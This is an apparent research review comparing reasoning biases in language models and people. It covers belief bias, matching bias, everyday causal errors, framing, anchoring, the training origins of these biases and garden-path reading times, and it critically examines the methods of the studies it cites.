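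The success of this method is only modest evidence that the overlap causes the bias. The vector contains every difference between the two tasks, including that only one prompt has premises, so it may reduce the bias just by making the model treat the problem more firmly as a question of logic.

### Why writing out steps helps

Using a chain of thought was a much more useful way to reduce the bias, because it also made the models more accurate. The content effect of Qwen2.5-32B fell to about 0.10 and its accuracy rose to about 95%. With a chain of thought, the content effect ranged from −0.006 to 0.147 across the ten models.

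However, the validity and plausibility vectors were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one, and cross-steering still worked. The bias nearly disappears with a chain of thought while the overlap remains, which is puzzling if the overlap causes the bias.

One possible answer is that plausibility only changes close decisions. Suppose a model starts with its evidence from the argument's form, adds 1 if the conclusion is plausible or subtracts 1 if it is implausible, and answers "valid" if the total is above zero. If the evidence from the form is only 0.5 or −0.5, plausibility decides the answer. If written steps strengthen that evidence to 3 or −3, plausibility no longer changes the answer.

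Bertolazzi and colleagues have some evidence that fits this. When the model used a chain of thought, its internal states for "valid" and "invalid" formed more distinct clusters, with fewer borderline cases. But they examined only the state just before the answer, so they could not see what happened while the model was writing its steps.

A chain of thought resembles deliberation in dual-process theory, which also overrules an intuition without necessarily removing it. Yet more time does not always make people less sensitive to content. In the selection task of Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but stayed near chance on arbitrary ones, so more time went with a larger content effect. These people may simply have been more careful than the rest, so we can't tell from this what extra time would do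 for everyone. Models also deliberate differently from people, because a model can reread every step it has written, while a person without pen and paper has to remember them.

### Where the bias might come from

Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for belief bias in language models. The models may have copied people's bad inferences, or models and people may both have adapted to a world where most of what they encounter is believable.

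Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a more specific conjecture that fits the common-problem reading. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model might see very few valid arguments with a false premise, like the one about whales, and so learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. This could happen even if the training text contained no logical mistakes.

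They did not test this conjecture. A direct test would be to train several models on text that differs only in how many valid arguments have false premises, and see whether the overlap and the bias change. If the bias instead comes from copying people's bad inferences, removing those inferences from the text should reduce it.

### More recent models

The best models of 2025 had almost no belief bias on ordinary syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments and measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The difference was under 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, all of which were right at least 99% of the time. The average over all 14 models was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.9, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

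The larger figures need some care because the test set is unbalanced. Half of the arguments use nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% where they agree and 26% where they conflict, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points even though the model used no beliefs. The measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues used would give such a model a content effect of zero. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so much of its score probably reflects a tendency to call arguments invalid regardless of their content.

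Poddar and colleagues also found that asking models to think step by step made no significant difference. But they told the models to respond with exactly one word, which may have left no room for written steps.

The bias also appears in Japanese. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that are all valid but have unbelievable conclusions. GPT-4o got about 80% right. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, got 98.8% at medium reasoning effort but only 69.2% at the minimum. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step through 100 problems it had failed, it got 87 right.

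Every argument in this set is valid, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", and a low score may reflect a general tendency to answer "no". The scores alone therefore cannot measure belief bias. The comparison between GPT-5-nano's scores at different effort levels is more informative, because the model and the problems were the same.

In the selection task, a large content effect remains even in reasoning models. Abe and colleagues tested nine models on rules about duties, such as one that nurses must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine did better on duties. Qwen3-32B, for example, got 98.8% right on duties and 60.0% on arbitrary rules. That 60% is far above what most people manage, but people also do better on duties.

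Abe and colleagues also looked at why the models chose the wrong cards. People might choose cards that would confirm the rule, or just the cards it mentions. Adding "not" to the rule distinguishes these explanations. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have a capital letter on its other side, a card showing D can no longer confirm it, but people still tend to choose D. This tendency to choose what the rule mentions is called matching bias.

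The models' choices mostly fitted matching bias too. When a card satisfied the second half of a rule about duties, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly chose it 52.5% of the time if the rule mentioned what was on the card, and 7.5% of the time if it did not. With arbitrary rules, however, the reasoning models wrongly chose cards the rule did not mention slightly more often than cards it did. People show matching bias with arbitrary rules, so the models resemble them only partly.

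Training for reasoning may even lead models to accept arguments that people reject. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on arguments where textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. In one, the premise is that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but most people would find it absurd. The four models accepted arguments of this kind almost every time. Even when told to judge by common sense and relevance, the two GPT-OSS models followed everyday judgement only about as often as formal logic.

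## Errors about everyday causes and effects

Few people meet syllogisms or card puzzles outside a classroom or laboratory, so belief bias may reveal little about how they ordinarily reason. In a 2026 study, Studdiford and Lupyan used very short stories about everyday events to look for content effects. They concluded that people and language models both reason about such events by matching patterns.

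They contrast pattern matching with using a world model, an internal representation that keeps the structure of a situation separate from the particular things in it. Someone with a world model of compass directions should find the questions about Ali turning around equally easy whether they involve a painting or a city. If people match patterns instead, a city may remind them of settings where north is fixed, while a painting may remind them of a room, where people seldom think about north.

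Lupyan found something similar in an earlier experiment with numbers. People can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones, but they often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who classify it correctly still say it is "less even" than 400.

### The task and its two formats

The study has 433 items in 11 categories. Each item is a story of about three sentences with a blank and two options for filling it. In the target format, the blank is in the outcome, so one reasons from cause to effect. In the context format, the blank is in the starting situation or the action, so one works back from the effect. These are four items about soup, with the share of people who chose the right answer and whether Gemma-3-27b preferred it:

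| Item | Format | Right answer | People | Gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___ | target | warmer | 85% | right |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___ | target | colder | 31% | wrong |
| The soup is on the ___. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets warmer. | context | stove | 100% | right |
| The soup is on the ___. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | context | table | 95% | wrong |

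People's accuracy was 85% when the soup was on the stove but 31% when it was on the table. Nearly everyone got the last item right, so people do know that a stove won't warm soup on a table. The model got both items about soup on the table wrong, so it shared people's error in one format but also failed in the other, where people rarely did.

The participants were 142 online workers, who each answered 55 items. For each item, they read the story, pressed a key to see the options, and picked the more likely one. Each item received about 18 answers, so the percentages for single items are rough.

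For models with public weights, the researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong option from that of the right one to measure how strongly the model preferred the right answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the other models, the researchers recorded only whether the answer was right.

### How closely the errors matched

People were right 71% of the time. When a second group saw items again later in the session, their accuracy the first time correlated with their accuracy the second time at 0.60, so people's errors were not just guesses. Some online participants might have used chatbots, which would create a false match between people's errors and the models', but the researchers found no separate cluster of participants who answered like a model.

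The correlation of 0.89 between people and Gemma-4-12b, the best match among the 46 models, is across categories of items, and the match is weaker for individual items. In stories where an action moves something, human accuracy was about 11 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in Gemma-4-12b's preference. Across 42 models with public weights, the average increase in human accuracy was 5 points in that category and about zero for compass questions about nearby objects. A typical model may therefore have trouble with the same categories as people, but not with the same items within them.

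Some details don't fit the explanation about rooms and maps either. People did better on compass questions about distant things, as it predicts, but they also did better on questions about whether a distant thing was in front of or behind Ali. In the June version, they got 75% of these right for cities and 68% for nearby objects. Thinking of a map should not help with "in front of", so distant things may be easier for some other reason.

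The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, so they had few errors to share with people. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on items that people found harder. When the chain of thought was twice as long, human accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower, even after the researchers accounted for category, format and another model's preferences.

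More capable models can make more human-like errors. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models 383 logic problems generated from a theory that predicts which fallacies people commit. The predicted fallacies made up a larger share of the wrong answers in the more capable models. Because this share is calculated only from wrong answers, it can rise even when a model commits fewer of the fallacies in total.

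### Changing a single word

In a follow-up, 175 new participants answered 96 items built from six stories. Each story had 16 versions that differed only in one noun, which was not supposed to affect the answer. In one story, Ali turned on the stove while a food or drink sat on the table. Participants answered correctly 79% of the time when it was coffee but less than 1% of the time when it was stew.

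Random guessing would be right about half the time, so nearly everyone must have thought the stew would get warmer. But the June version described people as fairly accurate about stew and usually wrong about broth, so the figures for particular foods need some caution.

A more basic problem is that the noun may matter after all, so a person with a good world model could give different answers for coffee and steak. Coffee is normally hot when someone puts it on a table, so it cools. Stew might be cold leftovers that Ali is about to heat. The other foods included steak, chicken and fish, which could have come straight from the fridge and would then get warmer on the table whatever Ali did with the stove.

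Other items have a defensible second answer too. In one, Ali has a bowling ball close by and throws it. The answer counted as right is that the ball is still close to Ali, presumably because bowling balls are heavy, but fewer than 10% of people chose it. In the soup story, a reader may assume that Ali is going to put the soup on the stove. The retest cannot rule out such readings, because someone who makes a sensible assumption once will probably make it again.

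The paper prints about half of the 433 items, and at least five of these have the wrong answer marked as right. In one, Ali is holding a tennis ball, a ping-pong ball is on the floor, and the question is what Ali does to bring the two closer together. According to the answer key, Ali drops the ping-pong ball. Four out of five people chose "picks up", and so did Gemma-3-27b. The scoring counted this answer as an error that people and the model shared, although it was correct.

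Five bad items out of more than 400 can't explain a correlation of 0.89. The items with two reasonable answers are a bigger concern, because they could make people look worse at reasoning than they are and make agreement between people and a model look like a shared failure.

Studdiford and Lupyan reply in part that the particular people and objects involved often do affect what happens in real life, so it makes sense to let them influence a prediction. They treat filling in unstated background as part of pattern matching. But someone who believes in world models can accept this and say that people filled in the wrong background and then reasoned about it correctly. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) say much the same in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, a conference abstract on their earlier work, where they describe some of the language models' mistakes as the result of applying the wrong model,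 often as people do.

### Two kinds of attention head

The researchers could not decide between these explanations from behaviour alone, so they looked inside the models. They wrote six altered versions of each item. Three had a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "painting" with "vase", and three had a change that should, such as replacing "North" with "South".

They then used activation patching, one attention head at a time, to measure how far each altered version moved the model's preference for the right answer on the original item:

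effect = | preference before patching − preference after patching |

Suppose a model prefers "North" by 4 points. Copying one head's activity from the vase version lowers the preference to 1, an effect of 3. Copying that head's activity from the "South" version lowers the preference only to 3.5, an effect of 0.5. This head is content-sensitive because it responds more to which object is in the story than to where the object is. A head with the opposite pattern is abstraction-sensitive.

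In the June version, the researchers first picked out the heads that most influenced the answers of an older model, Gemma-2-27b. In all 11 categories, changes that should not have mattered affected these heads more than changes that should have. This is good evidence that the model does not keep structure and content separate. But some substitutions were clumsy. One turns "The box is in the bin" into "The bin is in the bin", and a head might react to the new sentence because it is nonsense.

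The revised study tested what each kind of head contributes by ablating it in 15 models. As a comparison, the researchers also ablated heads chosen at random. The table gives the difference from that comparison, worked out from their regression results:

| Heads ablated | Correlation with people, Gemma-4-12b | Correlation with people, 15 models | Preference for right answer, Gemma-4-12b | Preference for right answer, 15 models |
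|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-sensitive | −0.21 | −0.12 | +0.65 | −0.26 |
| Abstraction-sensitive | −0.01 | +0.01 | +1.07 | +0.01 |

Ablating a model's content-sensitive heads made it match people much less closely. Ablating abstraction-sensitive heads affected the match no more than ablating random heads did. This suggests that the model's resemblance to people depends on the parts that respond to content.

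However, ablating the content-sensitive heads also made the 15 models less accurate on average, and this damage alone might explain why they matched people less well. The results for Gemma-4-12b count against this explanation. Ablating its content-sensitive heads weakened its preference for the right answer less than ablating random heads did, but reduced its match with people more. The average over all 15 models doesn't separate the two effects as clearly. The drop in average accuracy also suggests that content-sensitive heads help produce right answers as well as human-like errors, as one would expect if attention to detail is usually useful.

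### The step from models to people

Studdiford and Lupyan could not run such tests on people, so they used the activity of the models' attention heads to predict which items people would get wrong. They argue that if people's accuracy depends on the same details that activate the content-sensitive heads, people are probably matching patterns too.

The predictions were better than chance, but by less than some of the figures suggest. In the June version, seven heads and a label for which of the six stories an item came from together explained 66% of the variation in human accuracy in the follow-up, but the heads added only about 7 percentage points to what simpler predictors could explain. On the main set of items they added about 5 points, and heads chosen at random from the same model did about as well as the influential ones, so information about what people find hard seems to be spread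 widely through the model.

The heads still helped to predict human accuracy after the researchers accounted for how common each item's three-word sequences were and how probable its words were according to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. So, as far as these measures can detect, the match isn't just due to which words tend to occur together.

This doesn't establish that the model and people share a mechanism. A model trained on human writing could contain signals that track what people find difficult, even if people find it difficult for different reasons. The ablations show that content-sensitive processing causes the model's resemblance to people, but not what causes the errors in people. Someone who imagines Ali reheating a stew could make the same errors by using a world model.

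Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* takes the opposite view, that models often match human answers for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". It contrasts pattern completion with an understanding of how events produce outcomes. This contrast assumes that people don't reason by completing patterns, which Studdiford and Lupyan dispute.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, defend a broader version of the idea, in which pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence rather than a substitute for it. They replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with invented ones and asked models to translate the result. This left few clues besides word order, grammatical endings and small words such as "if" and "the". Gemini 2.5 Pro still recovered the gist of a passage about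 federal law overriding state law, although it guessed that the example concerned cigarettes instead of hearing aids.

In that experiment, a model succeeded by using structure after most of the content was gone, while in the stories about Ali, models failed because content interfered with structure. Lupyan and his colleagues call both pattern matching, which makes the account hard to test. It would be much easier to test if it predicted which details will change an answer, but Studdiford and Lupyan say they cannot yet make such predictions for the heads they studied.

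## Framing effects and other judgement biases

In the stories about Ali, it was often unclear whether a changed detail should change the answer. Framing experiments mostly avoid this problem by describing the same outcomes in two ways, so if people choose differently, the wording is the cause.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak of disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die:

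| Wording | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

On average, the risky option saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people and 400 die, the same as the certain option. Either choice is therefore defensible, but a consistent person should not switch because of the wording. Here, changing the wording reduced the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points.

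Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose that saving n people has a value of √n and losing n people has a value of −√n. In the first wording, saving 200 people for certain has a value of √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble has a value of 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option is better. In the second wording, 400 certain deaths have a value of −√400 = −20 and the gamble has a value of −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble is better.

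Researchers have tested language models on several other biases from the same tradition, three of which come up repeatedly.

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number shifts a person's estimate toward it. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, legal professionals rolled dice before proposing a prison sentence. Those who rolled a total of 3 proposed 5.28 months on average, while those who rolled a total of 9 proposed 7.81 months.

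The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. After reading that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

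### Why famous problems are weak evidence

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave twelve well-known problems of this kind to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It got six right, and its other six answers were all mistakes that people commonly make. It gave the tempting wrong answer to the Linda problem and to all three questions of the cognitive reflection test. In a separate test on choices between gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including a framing effect.

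Binz and Schulz did not think that GPT-3's twelve human-like answers out of twelve showed much. Its training text probably included the bat and ball problem along with both the common mistake and the correct solution, so neither answer shows what the model would do with an arithmetic problem it had never seen.

Altering a problem so that memory and reasoning lead to different answers can help show which one a model is using. Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", which makes no sense, and it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. They also altered a problem about a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue by asking how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%. People rarely make mistakes like these, so the altered problems revealed a difference between GPT-3 and people that the original problems did not.

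Remembering the correct answer to a familiar problem can also cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the Linda problem by adding to her description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The description makes the second option certain, but "bank teller" is the correct answer to the original problem. The paper gives a response from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of how reasoning can go wrong on this version.

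### Errors that grew and then vanished

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new problems modelled on the cognitive reflection test. In one original problem, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days. They cover half of it on day 47, though many people say day 24. In a new version, bats double in number every day and fill a cave in 60 days, so the cave is half full on day 59. A model that had only memorised the original would answer 47 or 24. An answer of 30 means the model has made the same error with new numbers.

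They gave the problems to ten OpenAI models and 455 people. The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant answers, and fewer than 5% of their responses were the tempting mistake. The results for larger models and people were:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

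The error became more common as models grew, passed the human rate, and then almost disappeared. The models' 80% error rate, though higher than people's, doesn't count against the idea that they were imitating people, because the researchers set them to give their most probable answer every time. A model that had learned that 55% of people say "30 days" would give that answer on every run.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from problems like the one about the bat and ball, which made simple subtraction give the correct answer. GPT-3-davinci-003 then got all of them right. This is consistent with GPT-3 getting the original problems wrong because it subtracts there too, which is also a common explanation of people's errors.

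Most of ChatGPT's answers included a chain of thought, but this cannot explain the whole improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right. They could not identify the cause because OpenAI had published so little about how it trained the model.

The conjunction fallacy has been more persistent in at least one recent system. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads a written question and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. Jev got nine cognitive reflection problems right every time, including three new versions. It also got a classic conjunction problem right in all 500 runs, but got an edited version wrong in all 500.

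The researchers then wrote 30 more conjunction problems, and Jev was wrong in 54% of runs. It got eleven of the problems right every time and nine wrong every time, so it wasn't guessing between the two options, although guessing would give a similar error rate. Someone who tested Jev only on the classic problem would have concluded that it never commits the fallacy.

### Framing in recent models

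Framing effects remain large in many models that answer without a chain of thought. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. The models could also choose to read up to four "cards" with more details about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option in the gain versions:

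| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, four of the six models had a larger gap than the 50-point gap found in 1981. A new group of 198 students had a gap of only 19 points when they opened one card or none. But the students saw different topics in the two wordings and always saw the gains wording first, so their results are only loosely comparable with the models'.

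More information seems to reduce the framing effect, but most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. That could push a model towards the safe option in both wordings without making it less sensitive to framing. The scenarios also keep the proportions of the disease problem, with 600 units at risk and a third of them safe, so a model could recognise the pattern even when the topic is a wildfire.

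Reasoning models behave quite differently from both people and conversational models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people new choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that only maximises its expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, which lack reasoning training, and 0.14 for people.

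Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were much more sensitive to framing than people were. Their measure makes this hard to interpret. They count a chooser as consistent if turning gains into losses reverses the choice, as maximising the expected payoff requires. But people who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses also reverse their choices, so the measure can classify the pattern seen in the disease problem as consistent.

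A framing effect can also appear in a model's probabilities but not in its answers. In the original problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of runs with the gain wording and 97% with the loss wording, so its answers looked almost unbiased. Yet the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points. In an edited problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human effect.

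When models give advice, framing seems to change whether they commit to a recommendation more often than it reverses the recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), as summarised in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing*, asked seven models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in about a third of cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer.

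### Telling the model which experiment it is in

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used altered problems and a second control to separate bias from knowledge of the experiment. Some prompts presented the problem as a routine task, while others named the experiment, for example as a study of anchoring bias. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For framing, 0 means no effect, and the human figure is about 0.50. For anchoring, 0 means the anchor had no effect on the model's estimate, 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did, and the human figure is about 0.49.

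| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, classic disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Framing, invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring, known facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 |

The disease problem was almost certainly in the model's training data, but the model chose the sure option in both wordings unless the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the framing effect was larger than in humans, and it was larger still in the invented scenario. The model therefore did more than repeat the published percentages. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied this to new material.

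This would be a kind of imitation, but a framing effect that appears only when someone names it is hardly a persistent bias. Bose used only one scenario of each type, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not hold for other scenarios. Naming the experiment may also have acted as an instruction to show the effect.

Anchoring followed a different pattern, and naming the experiment hardly affected it. The anchor had no effect on the model's estimates when the model could answer correctly without it, but the estimates almost matched the anchor when the quantity was invented. Using the anchor may be sensible in that case, since it was the only number available. People tend to fall between these extremes, perhaps because they usually know a little about what they are estimating.

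How strongly an anchor affects a model may depend more on the model's confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, but were swayed when they were accurate and unsure. A system would behave this way if it averaged its own estimate with any other number it was given, with more weight on whichever seemed more certain. That fits the common-problem reading, because such averaging is a good policy when the other number is informative. The same paper cites activation patching experiments that found anchoring effects in fairly early layers, but these do not yet show whether models average this way.

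The size of the anchoring effect varies a lot between studies. When Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a shoplifting case, raising the dice total from 3 to 9 added 0.3 months to the sentence, about an eighth of the increase among legal professionals. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found a median shift of 7 percentage points in six small models, compared with 20 in a classic human experiment, but the models answered several questions and the people only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the instructions, the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers, to show that these choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

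Some human biases barely appear in models. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, which is called the sunk-cost fallacy. Bose found almost no sign of this in gpt-oss-120B, even when the prompt named the experiment. However, the problems stated that stopping was more cost-effective. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that five models refused a vaccine in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases in a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse. If models simply copied biases from their training text, it would be hard to explain why they show some and not others.

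### Which stage of training produces the biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether biases come from pretraining, which produces a base model, or from later instruction training. They measured each of 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts designed to bring out that bias. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the expected direction.

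The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different sets of examples to teach them to follow instructions. They trained each pretrained model separately on each set. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing twelve models.

Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, when only the seed changed. Averaging over the three seeds gave a more stable profile, but its correlation with the profile of the developer's own version was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A single score from a single model is therefore weak evidence of how its training produced a bias.

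The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. Models trained on the same instruction examples should lie close together if those examples determine the biases, whereas models with the same pretrained base should lie close together if pretraining does.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
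|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction examples | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for none. The pretrained model predicted the bias profile better than the instruction examples did, and only its score was statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained. The pretrained model's score was still low, at 0.104. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, which means that much of the variation has some other source.

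The biases were not fully formed after pretraining. Instruction training brought out a strong tendency in both models on one measure of belief bias, moving T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Most of the biases kept their direction when the researchers swapped the instruction examples. Pretraining seems to have influenced the direction of a bias more than whether it was visible before instruction training.

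These results count against the idea that models get their biases mainly from the people who write example answers for instruction training. They fit the imitation reading better if models are imitating the much larger body of text used in pretraining. But the researchers did not vary that text, and OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Even if the text is the cause, a model might learn a bias from people's biased judgements, from psychologists' descriptions of them, or from ordinary patterns of language use that contain no errors. That last possibility would fit the common-problem reading.

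*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models can copy a bias. Models showed more loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, when the prompt described people as loss averse than when it described them as seeking gains. The effect was about as strong when the description came from fewer than 50 people as when it came from more than 10,000. But copying a bias from a prompt differs from absorbing one from billions of words of training text.

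Later training can also have a much larger effect than the swapped examples did. Ge and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B built from the same pretrained base, one trained for conversation and the other for reasoning. The reasoning version's choices were much closer to those of the ideal payoff maximiser, so a bias that begins in pretraining may not persist in the finished model.

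## Garden-path sentences and reading times

Framing and anchoring affect choices that people have time to think about, but people also make mistakes in reading, which is much faster. The start of a garden-path sentence leads readers to parse it in a way that a later word rules out. Readers slow down at that word, and some never understand the sentence correctly. Researchers can compare the slowdown with a model's surprisal at the same word.

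### One sentence, word by word

"The girl fed the lamb remained calm" is grammatical, though it may not seem so at first. After "The girl", a reader expects a verb for what the girl did, and "fed" seems to be that verb. But "fed" can also be short for "who was fed". "The lamb" fits both interpretations, since either the girl gave food to the lamb or someone gave lamb to the girl. Most readers prefer the first interpretation. But the next word, "remained", needs a subject, and the only one available is the girl who was fed the lamb.

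"The girl given the lamb remained calm" has the same structure but causes less trouble, because "given" cannot be the main verb.

The traditional explanation of the slowdown is reanalysis, in which the reader commits to one analysis, finds that it has failed, and rebuilds the sentence. Another possibility is that the reader keeps several analyses in mind with different probabilities, and "remained" forces a large shift in those probabilities.

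### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. It has no separate repair step. The time a person spends on a word rises linearly with the word's surprisal:

reading time = baseline + a × surprisal

Here a is the number of extra milliseconds per bit, and the baseline covers things like the length of the word.

Levy showed that surprisal also measures how much a word changes the reader's probabilities for the possible analyses. Suppose a reader who has seen "The girl fed the lamb" gives a probability of 1/16 to the analysis in which the girl was fed the lamb, and "remained" can follow only on that analysis. "Remained" is then 16 times less likely than in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", where that analysis is certain, so its surprisal is log₂ 16 = 4 bits higher.

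Equal ratios of probability should therefore have equal effects on reading time. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) note that a drop in a word's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 should slow readers as much as a drop from 0.0099 to 0.0001. Researchers cannot measure such small probabilities by asking people to guess the next word, so they use language models instead.

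On ordinary text, surprisal from language models correlates with reading times in many languages, and Shain and colleagues found in 2024 that it predicts them better than people's own guesses about the next word do. Models can hardly have copied this pattern from text, and the same is true of the time people take over syllogisms. The pattern fits the common-problem interpretation, because any system that predicts English well will assign some words lower probabilities than others.

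### The right direction but the wrong size

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly 2,000 people read garden-path sentences. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses counted as the reading time. Each ambiguous sentence had a clear version, such as the one with "who was" added, and ordinary sentences appeared in between.

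For sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher, so the model was also more surprised by the ambiguous version. On the ordinary sentences, reading time rose by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit. The predicted slowdown is therefore

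4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms,

which is nearly 40 times too small.

At this rate, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds would require 150 extra bits of surprisal. The three words together would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less likely in the ambiguous version than in the clear one. For comparison, if a model gave all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens the same probability, each token would have a surprisal of 15.6 bits.

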